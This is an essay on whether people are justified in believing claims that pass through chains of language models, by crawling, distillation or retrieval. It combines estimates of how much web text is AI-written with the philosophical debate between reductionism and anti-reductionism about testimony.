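# Secondhand testimony when language models learn from model-generated text

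## How a claim passes from one model to another

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean telling someone that something is so, in speech or in writing. In a column for Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Robin K. Hill applies the term to any act of telling between people, not just statements in court. Her example is that people know their own birthdays because their parents told them. People learn most of what they know about history, science or distant places in the same way.

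Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write sentences that read like testimony, and they learn to do so partly from text that other language models wrote. A claim that started with a witness can therefore pass through several models before another person reads it. Whether that person has good reason to believe the claim depends on what makes testimony believable and on what happens to the claim as it passes through the models.

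### Believing what one hears

Suppose a fan missed last night's match, and a friend who is a sports reporter with a good record tells her that her team won. Now suppose a stranger had told her instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* opens with a similar pair of cases because nearly everyone agrees that the fan should believe the friend, but people disagree about the stranger.

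The friend's word gives the fan justification, which means good enough grounds for holding the belief. Her belief could be justified and still be false, for example if her usually reliable friend misread the score. She can also lose her justification, and philosophers call a reason that removes it a defeater. Some defeaters count against the claim itself, as when she reads in a newspaper that her team lost. Others discredit the source. If she learns that her friend was looking at last week's results, she no longer has grounds for thinking that her team won, though she has no new evidence that it lost.

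When a friend tells a fan that her team won, the report is first-hand if the friend was in the stadium. If the friend heard the score from a colleague, the report is secondhand, and the fan depends on two people getting it right, only one of whom she knows. A testimony chain is a series of reports in which each reporter after the first relies on the one before. The fan may not realise that she is at the end of one, since "they won" sounds the same whether or not the speaker watched the game.

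Reductionism is the view that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if she has non-testimonial evidence that the speaker is reliable. Anti-reductionism (the encyclopedia's term is non-reductionism) is the view that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is reason not to. On both views, defeaters can overturn a belief. They disagree about whether a hearer may believe a stranger when she has no evidence for or against the stranger's reliability.

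### How a language model learns and answers

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This process rewards correct predictions equally whether the text is true or false. The model still learns facts, because it cannot reliably continue "The capital of France is" unless its weights favour "Paris".

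A pretrained model continues documents and is poor at conversation, so developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, and often on people's ratings of its answers, until it follows instructions. Later they update it. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) reviewed published accounts of several model families and found that developers typically reuse part of the old training text at each update and add newly collected web text.

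Much of the web text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that has archived web pages since 2008. The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) reports that developers train on filtered versions of the archive, and that the popular filters are simple and mostly remove pornography and boilerplate such as menu items. They would therefore probably keep a fluent summary written by a language model. Collection stops at a date called the model's knowledge cutoff. Outsiders usually learn little about the training data beyond that date because companies decide for themselves what to disclose, as the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out.

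Many chatbots can also search the web while they answer. Software around the model fetches pages and puts their text, along with the user's question, into the context window, the limited stretch of text the model can process at one time. This does not change the weights. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) contrasts retrieval, which keeps knowledge outside the model, with training on a text, which writes the knowledge into the weights.

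### Three routes from one model to another

A woman who lives beside a bridge sees workmen put up barriers on 14 May and tells a local reporter, who prints the date in an article. Someone asks a language model, model A, to summarise the article, and a website publishes the summary. The developer of model B collects that web page along with billions of others and trains the model on them. A year later a user asks model B when the bridge closed, and it answers "14 May".

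Only the woman saw anything. The article is already secondhand, and the user is several steps further removed, but the answer doesn't show how many. If model A had mistakenly written 15 May, the user would have received that date in the same even tone. Hill's column asks who the teller is when a chatbot answers, and whether a teller has to be human, or a single human. In the bridge story, these questions apply to both models.

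Model A's summary is synthetic text, meaning text written by a model. It reached model B through **crawling**, and nobody at model B's developer chose it. The Chinese company DeepSeek has described this happening to one of its own models. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), quotes a statement in which the company wrote that it trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic text. However, it had noticed that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models. A developer in this position knows that the crawl contains synthetic text and could estimate how much, but it doesn't know that a model wrote the page about the bridge.

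Crawling also makes training sets overlap, which Vu and colleagues think researchers had overlooked. Early versions of GPT, Llama and PaLM, from three competing companies, all drew on Common Crawl. A user who checks model B's date against a rival chatbot may be getting both answers from the same web page.

Other developers want synthetic text and spend money to make it. Deliberately training one model on another's outputs is called **distillation**, and it now happens on a very large scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the data firm DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the Trinity models of the American company Arcee AI. About 6.5 trillion of those came from rephrasing web pages. The firm selected good pages and had them rewritten, for instance as question-and-answer pairs, in a more instructional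 style, or more densely. The largest Trinity model trained on 17 trillion tokens in all, but the 8 trillion figure is how much synthetic text DatologyAI produced, not a measure of how much that model trained on. NVIDIA also released data with *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) that includes 2.5 trillion English tokens from Common Crawl, some of them synthetic rephrasings and machine translations.

*It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic text alone. A 600-million-parameter model trained on a synthetic collection beat two otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia and on educational PDFs. It scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended questions, even after the other two had received extra training in how to answer. These are small models, and a test score is a poor guide to how faithfully any particular claim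 came through. But the result explains why developers keep training models on synthetic text.

Here the developer knows that every document is synthetic, because it ordered them, but it may not know where the seed pages came from. Sirovatka and colleagues give quality as the criterion for a seed page, and a model-written page can meet it. If such a pipeline picked up the bridge summary, another model would rewrite text that had already been rewritten, perhaps as the question "When did the bridge close?" with only a date as the answer. A phrase like "a resident told the paper" could easily be lost.

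From outside, it can be hard to tell deliberate distillation from accidental intake of model outputs through web crawling, because either could leave traces of another model's phrasing. In January 2025, press reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had used OpenAI outputs to train its reasoning model R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) relates DeepSeek's reply to its paper's reviewers that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but that its base model had trained on the web and so had taken in whatever AI-generated text was there.

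Model B can also repeat the date without having trained on the summary. With **retrieval**, it can find the website when the user asks and read the date from the page. The developer knows least in this case, because software chooses the pages in seconds, after the developer has released the model, and model-written pages are seldom labelled as such. The user may be better off, because a chatbot that searches can show a link. The link is a piece of provenance, the record of where a claim came from and who or what passed it on. Weights ordinarily hold no such record. But the link leads only to the website, which may or may not point back to the newspaper.

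### How much of the web models have written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the most careful count in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026, and estimate that by August 2026 about 24 percent of crawlable pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The figure was 32.8 percent for pages entirely in English and 17 percent for pages with no English.

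Such figures rest on detectors, programs that guess from the wording whether a model had a hand in a text, and detectors err in both directions. Open Pangram, the main one in this study, caught roughly 72 percent of fully model-written English text in tests on material from outside its own training set. It also flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022, when there was next to nothing to find, and 28.5 percent of bilingual ones. The team corrected for both kinds of error and brought in a second detector for pages with English on them. The basic relation behind the correction is simple:

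flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram on English pages from the same archive in July 2026 and reported an uncorrected figure of 10 percent in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center essay. According to Pew's methodology, the detector flagged around 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT. With that false-alarm rate and a detection rate of 72 percent, the relation above gives a corrected figure of about 13 percent, still far below 32.8 percent. For missed pages alone to explain the gap, Pew's detector would have had to miss about seven in ten of the pages it was meant to detect.

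Perhaps it missed many, since Pew chose its own threshold for what to flag. The two teams also counted different things. Visokay and colleagues left out every page with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and that rule and failed captures together removed 42 percent of the archive. It is unclear how much of the disagreement each of these explains. The corrected estimate is better founded, but its stated range for English pages, 32.2 to 33.4 percent, looks much too narrow given the other estimate of 10 percent.

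The shares are higher among new pages. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, took English pages from the Internet Archive as they first appeared and classed about 35 percent of those from the first half of 2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Their detector, the commercial Pangram v3, made no errors on texts of more than 50 words in their own trials. Those trials used only 20 model-written and 20 human texts for each length range, so they could have missed an error rate of several percent. Pangram paid for the use of its software through a research grant, which the team applied for after choosing the detector. Pew also found a share of 35 percent among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The two figures are less comparable than they seem, because Pew's pools more than three years of pages and only 10 to 15 percent of pages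 carry a date.

Looking only at articles and listicles, the marketing agency Graphite estimates that about half are mainly AI-written. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that Graphite ran 55,400 English pages through three detectors and found that the share has been level since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues, by contrast, find that growth has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year to 8.1 since January 2025. Both can be right, because if models write half of all new articles every year, the model-written share of the whole web will keep rising as new pages are added and old ones disappear.

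Model-written text is also unevenly spread across the web. Visokay and colleagues estimate its share at 29.5 percent for .com addresses and about 6 percent for .edu and .gov. They estimate 27.5 percent for the sites with the fewest important links to them and 11.6 percent for the best connected. A small commercial site that reposts summaries of local news is in the part of the web where model-written text is most common. These figures are not shares of training data, because developers filter what they crawl and weight some sources more than others.

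Detector results also don't show how many claims came from a model. A council officer who writes a notice about the bridge and has a chatbot tidy the grammar may produce a page that a detector flags, although she supplied the date herself. If a blogger takes the date from model A and puts it in his own words, no detector will flag his page. Model-written text can also be accurate. Dolezal and colleagues had 50 people fact-check claims from their monthly samples and found no significant link between the amount of AI text in a month and the rate of refuted claims. With only 33 months to compare, they could have missed a modest effect.

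## Reductionism: trust in a source must be earned

The user who got "14 May" from model B has very little evidence beyond the sentence on her screen. A reductionist would say that this isn't enough to justify her belief in the date.

Most reductionists trace the view to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. His 1748 chapter *Of Miracles* is mainly about whether anyone should believe reports of miracles, but it begins with ordinary reports. Hume thinks nobody can work out by thought alone that one kind of thing goes with another. People expect fire to burn wood because they have seen it do so many times. A report and the event it describes are also separate things, and we infer the event from the report only because "we are accustomed to find a conformity between them".

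So some reports deserve more belief than others. Hume says a report is weaker when the witnesses contradict each other, are few, have something to gain, hesitate, or insist too violently. A report of an unusual event is also weaker, because the hearer's experience of honest witnesses then conflicts with her experience of what usually happens.

Hume also explains why reports are so often true. People have fairly good memories, are inclined to tell the truth, and feel ashamed when someone catches them in a falsehood. We learn these facts about people from experience too. *David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony* (Faulkner 1998) argues that readers have misunderstood which regularities Hume meant, and that his case rests more on knowledge of human nature than on a count of reports that came true. *Is Hume really a reductivist?* (2002) goes further and denies that Hume had any theory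 of testimony. Whoever is right about Hume, counting true reports and explaining why they are true provide different kinds of evidence. A chatbot's user can count its correct answers, but she can't attribute them to shame at being caught in a falsehood.

### Testimony in general, or this speaker now

Global reductionists want evidence that testimony in general is reliable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a friend says he has a new puppy, and the hearer reasons that he probably does because most of what people tell her is true. Local reductionists want evidence about this speaker on this occasion, such as that he has been right about his pets before.

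The global version works better for strangers, since a traveller who asks for directions knows nothing about the man she stops but a good deal about people in general. But it treats all testimony as one kind of thing. People are very reliable about what music they like and much less so about politics, so their average reliability is a poor guide to how far to trust them on either subject.

Elizabeth Fricker, an Oxford philosopher, defends the local version. In *Against Gullibility* (1994), she attacks the idea that a hearer has a "presumptive right" to assume that any speaker is trustworthy unless something special counts against it. She calls this a charter for the gullible. One argument for the right is that people clearly gain knowledge from what others tell them, but a hearer can't generally confirm for herself that a speaker is trustworthy, so she must be entitled to trust without confirmation.

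Fricker accepts that people gain knowledge from testimony and argues that they can check speakers. Her case depends on defining modestly what they have to check. A speaker is trustworthy about a particular statement if she is sincere in making it and competent on the point, meaning that if she sincerely asserted it, it would be true. Both conditions are about the speaker, so a hearer can have evidence for them without already knowing whether the statement is true. A hearer who already knew would not be learning it from the speaker, just as a fan who was in the stadium doesn't learn the score from a friend who reports it correctly.

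A hearer uses amateur psychology to judge a speaker's sincerity and competence, asking why she is saying this and how she would know. A track record helps, but Fricker thinks that understanding why the speaker says something is better. She mentions Bertrand Russell's chicken, which would have been less surprised to be killed if it had thought about what its feeder wanted.

Fricker expects hearers to stay alert, mostly without thinking about it, so that they would notice any signs of lying or confusion. They don't have to vet strangers thoroughly. While they stay alert, they may assume that a speaker is sincere. They may also assume that the speaker is competent on subjects where people are nearly always right, such as their own names, what they had for breakfast or a familiar object in front of them. On other subjects, hearers need to know something specific about the speaker. Fricker argues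 that false statements are common, and that it's irrational to assume something has a feature when a significant share of things of its kind lack it.

Shogenji (2006), in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*, thinks these defaults amount to anti-reductionism. Fricker answers that a presumptive right excuses the hearer from monitoring the speaker, while her defaults don't. That is a real difference, but it matters only to the extent that monitoring works, and the encyclopedia reports psychological evidence that people are not very good at detecting false testimony. Other researchers dispute this. If people are bad at it, Fricker's account of sincerity is weakened, since she assumes that liars often give themselves away by their manner. Her account of competence is less affected, because it depends on knowing what a speaker was in a position to find out.

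### Coady's objection

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady raised the best-known objection to global reductionism in his 1992 book on testimony. A hearer who tries to show that testimony is mostly true by comparing reports with the facts can't use facts she learned from other people, because she would be assuming what she wants to show. Her own observations give her far too little to go on. Coady pointed out that many people have never seen a baby born, and that most have never examined the circulation of the blood or the geography of the world. Asking a second person to confirm a report doesn't help, because someone then has to vouch for that person.

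Fricker concedes that the global project is hopeless, because everyone learned a language and a picture of the world by trusting adults before they could do anything else. But she thinks nobody needs to justify all testimony at once. An adult may judge a speaker using everything she now believes, including what people have told her, provided she doesn't take that speaker's word that he can be trusted. This demands less than the encyclopedia's definition of reductionism, which excludes reasons that ultimately rest on testimony.

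Shogenji defends the global version instead. A hearer, he argues, can treat the credibility of testimony as a hypothesis and test it, without assuming it at the start. Call the hypothesis C. Let T be the fact that certain reports exist, and N something the hearer observes for herself. By the rules of probability:

if P(N given C and T) > P(N given T), then P(C given N and T) > P(C given T)

If an observation would be more likely were testimony credible, then making that observation supports the credibility of testimony. In his example, a woman hears that it is snowing in Maine and that southbound trains usually come from there. If people mostly tell the truth, the next southbound train should have snow on its roof. She looks, and it does. She has assumed only that people made these reports, not that either report was true.

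Suppose she starts 50 percent confident that testimony is credible. She thinks snow on the roof is 80 percent likely if the testimony is credible and 20 percent likely if it isn't. Seeing the snow raises her confidence to 80 percent, and a second independent observation of the same strength would raise it to about 94 percent.

Shogenji thinks that people gather evidence of speakers' credibility as they learn to talk. A child hears someone say "amer" while tasting something that the child also finds bitter. This supports two ideas together, that "amer" means bitter and that speakers tend to say what is true. By the time she understands the language, she has gathered evidence that its speakers are credible.

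This answers the charge of circularity, but it is less clear how far the support extends. Tasting bitter things alongside people who also call them bitter is good evidence that people are truthful about tastes. It is much weaker evidence that they are right about the circulation of the blood, where a speaker can be honest and still wrong. Fricker's objection to lumping all testimony together still applies.

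### Young children

Iizuka (2024), in *Implications for the Testimonial Reductionism/Anti-Reductionism Debate from Psychological Studies of Selective Trust*, sets out another objection to reductionism, based on young children. Reductionists say that a hearer needs positive reasons to trust a speaker. Young children lack the mental capacity to have such reasons, so if reductionists are right, nothing a young child believes on someone's word is justified. But a three-year-old whose father tells her that dinner is ready is surely justified in believing him, so reductionism must be false.

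Lackey (2005), in *Testimony and the Infant/Child Objection*, replies that if the infant/child objection defeats reductionism, a variant of it defeats anti-reductionism too. Both views require that the hearer has no defeaters. A child who can't weigh reasons meets this requirement only because the child is incapable of having defeaters, and Lackey thinks that isn't enough. Her reply removes anti-reductionism's advantage, but it doesn't show how a child could meet the reductionist's demand.

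Experiments on children help more. In a typical one, two people give a child different names for the same object, and the researchers see whom she believes. Iizuka reports that children from about three favour informants who have been accurate or who have relevant expertise, though the informant's age and familiarity also sway them. *Entitled to Trust?* (2012) also describes children as sensitive to both signs of unreliability and positive reasons for trust. As Iizuka points out, such experiments can show that children adjust their trust when there is reason to, but not that a child can think about reliability as such or say why she believes someone. A strict reductionist might ask for that.

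On Shogenji's view, it is enough that the child's own experience would support the inference, whether or not she could make it. Fricker takes a stricter view in *Against Gullibility*, where a child at the stage of simple trust can't yet defend what she believes. Fricker suggests that anyone who finds this too harsh may really be objecting to the idea that knowledge requires justification. Shogenji's answer is more attractive, but it works only because the child can see and taste some of the things people talk about.

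### The bridge, one link at a time

Hume and Fricker wrote about people talking to people, so applying their demands to the bridge story extends their view. The reporter can meet those demands most easily. The woman is telling him about barriers outside her own house, and Fricker allows him to assume she is competent on that kind of subject. He can also watch her as she speaks and walk to the bridge to check what she says.

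The owner of the website that published model A's summary needs evidence that the newspaper is reliable and that model A summarises faithfully. He can check model A by comparing a few dozen summaries with their articles. But even if every summary is faithful, the comparison gives him no evidence that the articles are right.

Model B's developer can't assess each page it collects the way Fricker's hearer assesses a speaker, but it can test model B's answers. It might ask about several hundred road closures and compare the answers with the highway authorities' records. Those records are testimony too, but Fricker would allow them, since nobody is taking model B's word for its own reliability. Under the encyclopedia's stricter definition, someone would eventually have to check some of the roads in person. Agreement with a rival chatbot would be much weaker evidence, since the two models' training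 data may overlap.

A good result on one kind of question would count only for questions of that kind. A model can do well on school science and badly on local news, for much the same reason that people are more reliable about what they had for breakfast than about politics. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, adds that accuracy varies with the chatbot, the topic and the wording of the question, and that a company may change its system between one conversation and the next. He concludes that a single reliability figure would make no sense. Separate figures for each subject and version could still be useful, and a local reductionist ought to ask for them.

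The user is less able than the developer to judge whether a model is reliable. Readers often judge an unfamiliar writer by style, and Magnus explains that this usually works because people who can write like physicists have generally learned some physics. A model learns the style directly from text, so its fluency is a much weaker sign that it has the facts right. Fricker's alert hearer would do no better, because she would have no face or voice to assess.

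Magnus also argues that a chatbot can't be an authority because it has no concern for the truth. For a reductionist, this doesn't rule out trusting it, since a thermometer has no such concern either. In *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, Álvarez and Espinosa (2024) use the thermometer to illustrate this kind of trust, in which a person relies on a reading because she has independent reasons to expect it to be right. Fricker describes a similar case, which she excludes from testimony. Someone might treat a group of creatures as a barometer and learn about the world from correlations between their noises and their surroundings, without regarding them as speakers. The user could treat model B the same way and learn something from it, although by Fricker's definition she wouldn't be learning from testimony.

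She would need a record of readings, though. Suppose she asks model B thirty questions about recent events in her town, checks each answer herself and finds them all correct. A model that gets one question in ten wrong would still pass that test about 4 percent of the time. That's decent evidence, but it covers only her town and this version of the model, and few users will go to the trouble. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that generative AI moves the work of evaluation onto users and makes it easier to skip, but doesn't measure this risk.

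If model B links to the newspaper's article, the user can read it. Her grounds for trusting it are then the newspaper's track record, which she may know something about, and the chatbot has only helped her find the article.

### A learner that has only text

Model B is a harder case. Philosophers dispute whether a model has beliefs, but suppose that it does and that it has only ever taken in text. This is a simplification, since many current models also train on images or can run programs. Neither *Against Gullibility* nor Shogenji's paper discusses such a learner, so the consequences drawn below are this report's own inferences from them.

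Under the encyclopedia's definition of reductionism, the learner has almost no justified beliefs about the world beyond its texts, because it has almost nothing but testimony. Shogenji's defense of reductionism fails here because the learner has never tasted anything bitter or looked at the roof of a train.

The exceptions are claims about text itself. If the newspaper article and the website's summary are both in its training data, the learner could check whether they match without trusting anyone. It could check quotations and sums in the same way, but it couldn't check the article's description against the bridge itself.

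Agreement among texts might instead give grounds for trusting a report. Fricker's version of reductionism allows this, since it lets hearers judge each report in light of everything else they believe. Suppose the training data also includes a bus timetable with a diversion from 14 May and a letter to the newspaper, dated 16 May, complaining about the detour. The simplest explanation of all three documents is that the bridge closed on 14 May.

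Text can carry a lot of information about what produced it. Magnus discusses a 2023 experiment in which Kenneth Li and collaborators trained a GPT model only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. The model became good at suggesting legal moves, and the team found strong evidence that it had formed an internal representation of the board. But those records followed the rules of Othello. If someone had generated them under a slightly different rule, the model would presumably have learned the wrong game just as well.

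The bridge documents have the same limitation. If each page were no more likely to give 14 May as the closing date when the bridge closed that day than when it closed on another, any number of agreeing pages would leave the probability of that date unchanged. Agreement is evidence for the date only if the pages already have some tendency to match the facts, and a reductionist wants independent evidence of that tendency.

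The learner could try Shogenji's method and use some texts to predict others. If reports of snow in Maine are true, the learner should also find reports of late trains. But it would find those reports whether the trains were late or the writers had copied one another, and copying is a serious possibility on a web with so much model-written text. The woman on the platform can tell which happened by looking at the train.

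*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of human testimony more consistently than the identity of sources, their provenance or the defeaters that came with them. That would add to the difficulty, because a learner that has lost track of who wrote what can't tell three witnesses from one witness copied twice. We need experiments to find out how well real models weigh their sources. But even a learner with perfect records would need some reason to think that its best sources were in contact with the world.

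So agreement among texts doesn't satisfy the strict reductionist, because the learner can't use it to find out whether its texts are mostly sound. If they are, agreement can help the learner sort better claims from worse ones.

The remaining option is to apply the demand for reasons to the people who build and use the model. A person who relies on a thermometer needs a reason to trust it, but the thermometer doesn't need a justification for reading 20 degrees. This seems the best reading for a reductionist. It also explains why the text-only learner is a weaker objection than the young child. It's hard to accept that a three-year-old has no good grounds for believing that dinner is ready, but much easier to accept the same about model B and the bridge.

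A developer can check only a tiny fraction of what its model will tell people, which brings back a version of Coady's problem. We can learn a lot from a small sample of human testimony because we know roughly why people tell the truth and when they are likely to get things wrong, and we can apply that knowledge to people we have never met. Nobody has such a well-tested understanding of language models, so the samples have to be larger and someone has to repeat the sampling for each new version.

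A user who has neither seen nor run such tests is therefore not justified in believing model B about the bridge, even though 14 May is correct. Fricker allows that people reasonably check a source more carefully when a mistake would do them more harm. A user who is only curious may not mind being wrong, but one who runs a shop by the bridge and is claiming compensation from the day it closed should ring the council.

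## Anti-reductionism: trust is the default

An anti-reductionist would say the user may believe "14 May" at once. The user has no record of model B's past answers, but she has no reason to doubt this one, and on this view that is enough. Whether this also holds for a language model depends on why people may trust one another without checking, which anti-reductionists have explained in several ways.

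### Reid and Coady

The oldest explanation comes from Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher and critic of Hume. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), he described two inborn dispositions that suit each other. The principle of veracity is a tendency to say what one believes. People need a motive to lie but not to tell the truth, so even a habitual liar tells the truth most of the time. The principle of credulity is a tendency to believe what others say.

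Reid's evidence for credulity was that young children believe nearly everything they are told, and grow more suspicious as they discover that some of what they hear is false. If people trusted reports only because past reports had matched the facts, as Hume thought, the youngest children would trust least, since they have the least experience.

An inborn tendency to trust testimony could still be a bad one, and Reid defended it by comparing testimony with the senses. He thought that both deserve trust unless there is reason to doubt them, though *Reid on Testimony and Perception* notes that he admitted both can fail. Nobody can show that the senses are reliable without using them, so a reductionist who demands independent evidence for testimony has to explain why the senses don't need it too. Reid's default trust isn't blind, because people also have some sense of when to distrust a speaker.

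Coady had argued that nobody could check testimony in general, but his 1992 book also offered a positive argument. Imagine a community of Martians whose reports have no connection with the facts. A Martian uses the same word when a tree is in view, when a river is, and when nothing is there. Neither human visitors nor Martian children could ever work out what the word meant. So a community can't share a language unless its members' reports are true often enough to connect words to things, and we shouldn't regard the general reliability of testimony as a lucky discovery.

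Shogenji used the same facts about learning words for the opposite purpose, treating them as evidence that a child collects in favour of testimony. Coady's argument, like Shogenji's, works best for simple words, and it gives even less support to a language model. The words in model B's answer have their meanings because people used them to talk about bridges and dates long before anyone built model B, so the answer could get every date wrong and still be intelligible.

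### Burge's acceptance principle

The most ambitious defence of default trust is the philosopher Tyler Burge's 1993 paper "Content Preservation". Under his acceptance principle, a person may accept what someone presents as true if she understands it and has no stronger reason against it. Burge calls this kind of right an entitlement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, someone can have an entitlement without having reasons for her belief or being able to say why she may rely on the source. For example, a three-year-old can be entitled to believe her father when he tells her that dinner is ready.

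Burge treats a sentence that makes sense as a sign that a rational being produced it, because expressing a claim normally takes a mind with beliefs and intentions. A rational being's senses, memory and powers of inference mostly give it true beliefs, and it corrects some of its mistakes. Burge concludes that what such a being presents as true is probably true.

The obvious objection is that lying can be rational. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth, regardless of the person's interests. A liar may be acting rationally overall, but one function of her reason conflicts with another. A hearer may presume that the speaker's reason is working properly unless there are special grounds for suspicion.

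Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, accepts the principle but rejects this argument for it. He points out that a thing can have a function and still usually fail at it. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, but hardly any do. He also compares testimony to memory, which gives true beliefs only if true beliefs went in. Much of what people tell each other comes from perception, and Burge later gave up the idea that perception has to be reliable.

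Graham's last and most damaging doubt is that the purpose of reason may be to give me true beliefs, but not to give them to you. Telling someone something is an action, and people weigh practical reasons when they decide how to act. On this account, a person who lies for a good reason needn't be at odds with herself.

If Graham is right, people may well be entitled to trust each other, but their reliability could depend on ordinary facts about human social life, which might not hold for a source that has no part in it. Burge's own argument would apply to any rational being, human or not, but its first step is less secure than it was in 1993. A fluent paragraph about a bridge was then excellent evidence that somebody had thought about a bridge, but language models now produce such paragraphs whether or not anybody has.

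Burge also originally thought that some beliefs learned from other people get none of their support from the senses. Christensen and Kornblith objected in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* (1997) with the case of Ben, who can learn that it is three o'clock by asking Mary or by looking at a clock. He relies on his hearing in the first case just as he relies on his sight in the second, and he doesn't consciously work anything out in either. By 2011 Burge had dropped the claim, though for a different reason. Graham notes in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (2018) that Burge kept the argument from intelligibility to truth.

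### Burge on computer proof

Burge had already considered a machine as a source in his 1998 paper "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds". In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them all, which was far more than any person could do by hand. Some philosophers concluded that mathematics had become partly experimental, since the theorem depended on the reliability of the computer.

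Burge disagreed, again by comparison with memory. A mathematician halfway through a long proof remembers that she has already proved a lemma, and carries on without first testing her memory. The lemma rests on the reasoning she remembers, not on a statistic about how often she remembers correctly. Appel and Haken's program did the reasoning they would have done themselves, only faster, so Burge thought they could rely on its output in the same way unless they had reason to think something had gone wrong. He called the things people may rely on in this way "rational sources, or resources for reason" (quoted by Christensen and Kornblith), and a computer can be a resource for reason without having a mind.

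This argument depends on knowing what the program does, so it does not easily extend to model B. Appel and Haken could in principle have said at any moment which map their computer was checking and how. Nobody can give a comparable account of the billions of weights that produce "14 May". In mathematics, a model can write a proof in a formal language, and a simple program whose every step people understand can check it. The reader can then rely on the checker instead of the model, but no such checker exists for bridge closures.

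### Whether a chain can create knowledge

Many anti-reductionists, including Burge, also hold the transmission view. On this view, a hearer can come to know something through a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Gretchen, who says that the bakery is closed. Her listener can come to know this from her if she knows it, but not if she is only guessing, even if her guess is right.

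The main argument for the view is another comparison with memory. A person can't know something by remembering it unless she knew it before. Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* quotes Burge as writing that a purely preservative process "adds no force to a justification or entitlement". If the same is true of each link in a chain of testimony, the chain can carry knowledge a long way but can't create any.

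This doesn't contradict the acceptance principle. The hearer has an entitlement of his own, and on Graham's reading of Burge he has it even when the speaker had no good grounds to pass on. If Gretchen was guessing, her listener may still be entitled to believe that the bakery is closed, though he doesn't know that it is.

The transmission view handles some cases very well. Suppose the reporter in the bridge story misheard the woman and wrote "15 May", and a typing error at the newspaper changed the date back to 14 May. The readers would have a true belief, but it seems wrong to say that they know when the bridge closed. The transmission view explains why, since the reporter didn't know the date and so couldn't pass that knowledge on.

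### Lackey's counterexamples

Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample involves Stella, a creationist schoolteacher who doesn't believe that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She has read the textbooks and tells her biology pupils that they did, and the pupils believe her. Lackey thinks the pupils now know this, but Stella doesn't, because she doesn't believe it.

*Testimony Without a Testifier*, sotto voce's blog post about AI output, retells the case of the consistent liar. Bertha has a brain injury that makes her mistake every deer for a horse and also makes her report every such "horse" as a deer. Her statements about deer are therefore completely reliable despite her false beliefs. She tells her neighbour Henry, correctly, that she saw a deer on the trail. Henry has good evidence that her reports are reliable, and Lackey thinks he knows there was a deer.

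A third case concerns justification. An eye doctor tells Persia that his drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. He is nearly always right, but this time he is wrong and her vision is fine. She irrationally ignores him, sees a badger in the car park, and later tells her friend Fred. The doctor's warning defeats Persia's justification, but Fred has never heard it, so he can know about the badger when she doesn't. Persia has passed on the claim without its defeater. This does Fred no harm because the warning was mistaken, but if it had been correct, he would have received an unreliable report without the warning.

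Lackey concludes that people learn from each other's words and not from each other's beliefs. The statement must be reliable, which means roughly that the speaker wouldn't have made it if it were false. In another of her examples, Jill truthfully tells Phil that she saw an orca from her boat, but she is starting a whale-watching business and would have said so anyway. Phil's belief is true, but he doesn't know that she saw an orca, because she would have told him the same thing if she hadn't.

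Lackey, however, rejects anti-reductionism because she thinks a hearer also needs some positive reason to trust the speaker, though a weaker one than reductionists demand. She imagines a person who sees aliens drop a notebook that seems to be in English and to report that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the notebook, but she also has no idea whether these aliens keep diaries or write fiction, so believing it would be silly.

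Defenders of the transmission view can easily reply to the Stella case. The scientists who wrote her textbooks knew about human evolution, and she passed on their knowledge without sharing it. Defenders can therefore relax the rule to require that someone earlier in the chain know the fact and that the people in between preserve it. According to the encyclopedia, much recent work takes this general line, distinguishing versions of the transmission view and arguing that some escape the counterexamples.

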